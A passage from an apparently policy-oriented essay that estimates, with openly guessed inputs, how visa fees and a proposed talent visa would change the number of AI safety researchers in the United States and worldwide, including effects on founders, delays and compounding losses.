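The laboratory researcher's chance rises by 6 percentage points, and the start-up researcher's falls by 47. If half of the researchers on this route work for each kind of employer, the average fall is about 20 points, so p is 0.2. The other inputs stay at their earlier middle values:

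D = 150 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 4.5

The United States loses about three researchers a year and the world about one. The shift between employers is larger, with start-ups losing about five people and laboratories gaining one.

The estimate depends most on p. If every safety employer paid the fee, p would be about −0.2, and the United States would gain three researchers a year. If safety employers cut back as sharply as employers hiring from abroad did under the 2025 charge, p would be about 0.7, and the United States would lose about nine researchers a year and the world about five. No other input, changed alone, raises the world loss above three.

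Adding the losses from the two fees would count some graduates twice, because a graduate who leaves because of the OPT fee can't also be lost to the H-1B fee. The H-1B estimate would also have to change if OPT became unaffordable, since the three lottery attempts in the table depend on OPT.

### A talent visa for 50 safety researchers

Now suppose that a country creates a talent visa and 50 safety researchers arrive on it each year. The world gains fewer than 50, because some of them would have done safety work anyway. Let a be the share who would have done so in posts that stay empty after they leave, and let c be the share who take places that newcomers to the field would otherwise have filled:

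- World gain = 50 × (1 − a − c)
- Country's own gain = 50 × (1 − c)

The values of a and c are guesses. A visa that requires a record of safety research will mostly attract people who already do it, so a could easily be 0.6. If a is 0.6 and c is 0.2, the country gains 40 researchers and the world gains 10.

Changing a has a larger effect than changing c. The world gains 25 researchers when a is 0.3 and loses five when a is 0.9. It loses researchers because some visa holders leave a post empty in one country and take a job that would have gone to a newcomer in another. Raising c from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the result from a gain of 15 to a loss of five.

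A government that wanted to enlarge the world's safety workforce should therefore look for people who would otherwise leave the field. If a were 0.1 and c were 0.2, 20 visas for such people would add 14 researchers to the world total, more than the 50 visas in the middle case. Fellowships would be a natural place to find candidates. According to MATS, 75 of the 98 researchers in one recent programme continued into a six-month extension. If half of those 75 were foreign, a single cohort would supply about 37 candidates, although many might find another visa or carry on with safety research at home.

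### What a headcount leaves out

A replacement counts as one person even if she is less productive than the researcher whose place she takes. In the invented example, suppose that replacements do 80% as much useful research as the people they replace, and that those who move abroad do 90% as much as they would have done in the first country. The world then loses the work of about 11 researchers rather than eight:

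27 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 11

The world can lose useful research even when d + r = 1 and the headcount stays the same. But replacements might just as easily be better than the people they replace, especially when selection is as unreliable as it seems to be at MATS.

Founders could matter more than differences between individual researchers. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 have co-founded active AI safety start-ups. If the same share applied to the 15 people whom the OPT fee stops in the middle case, one or two of them would have become founders. The active organisations in the 2025 headcount have about nine people on average. If each has two founders, that is four or five jobs per founder, so the fee could prevent about seven jobs in addition to the yearly loss already estimated, or slightly fewer after subtracting the founders. This is probably too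 high, since MATS alumni are a select group, some founders would start the same organisation in London, and some of their staff would find other safety jobs. Losing a future mentor has a similar effect, but only from the time she would have had enough experience to supervise others.

Delay also reduces research time without changing the eventual headcount. In the middle case, about 37 foreign entrants a year rely on OPT, and 22 or 23 of them still enter the field. If each spends three months finding another visa and cannot do research meanwhile, the field loses five or six researcher-years. In the first year, that is slightly more than the loss from people who never enter.

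The yearly losses add up. Suppose the OPT fee reduces the number of people entering the field worldwide by 4.5 a year, and 10% of safety researchers leave the field each year, which is another guess. After five years, the workforce would be about 18 people smaller than without the fee. If the number of entrants and the loss both grew by 21% a year, the gap would be about 29 people.

Repealing the fee at that point would let new entrants in, but it would not immediately replace the people kept out in the first year. Those people would have had five years' experience by then, and some would have been ready to lead the teams that newcomers need to join.
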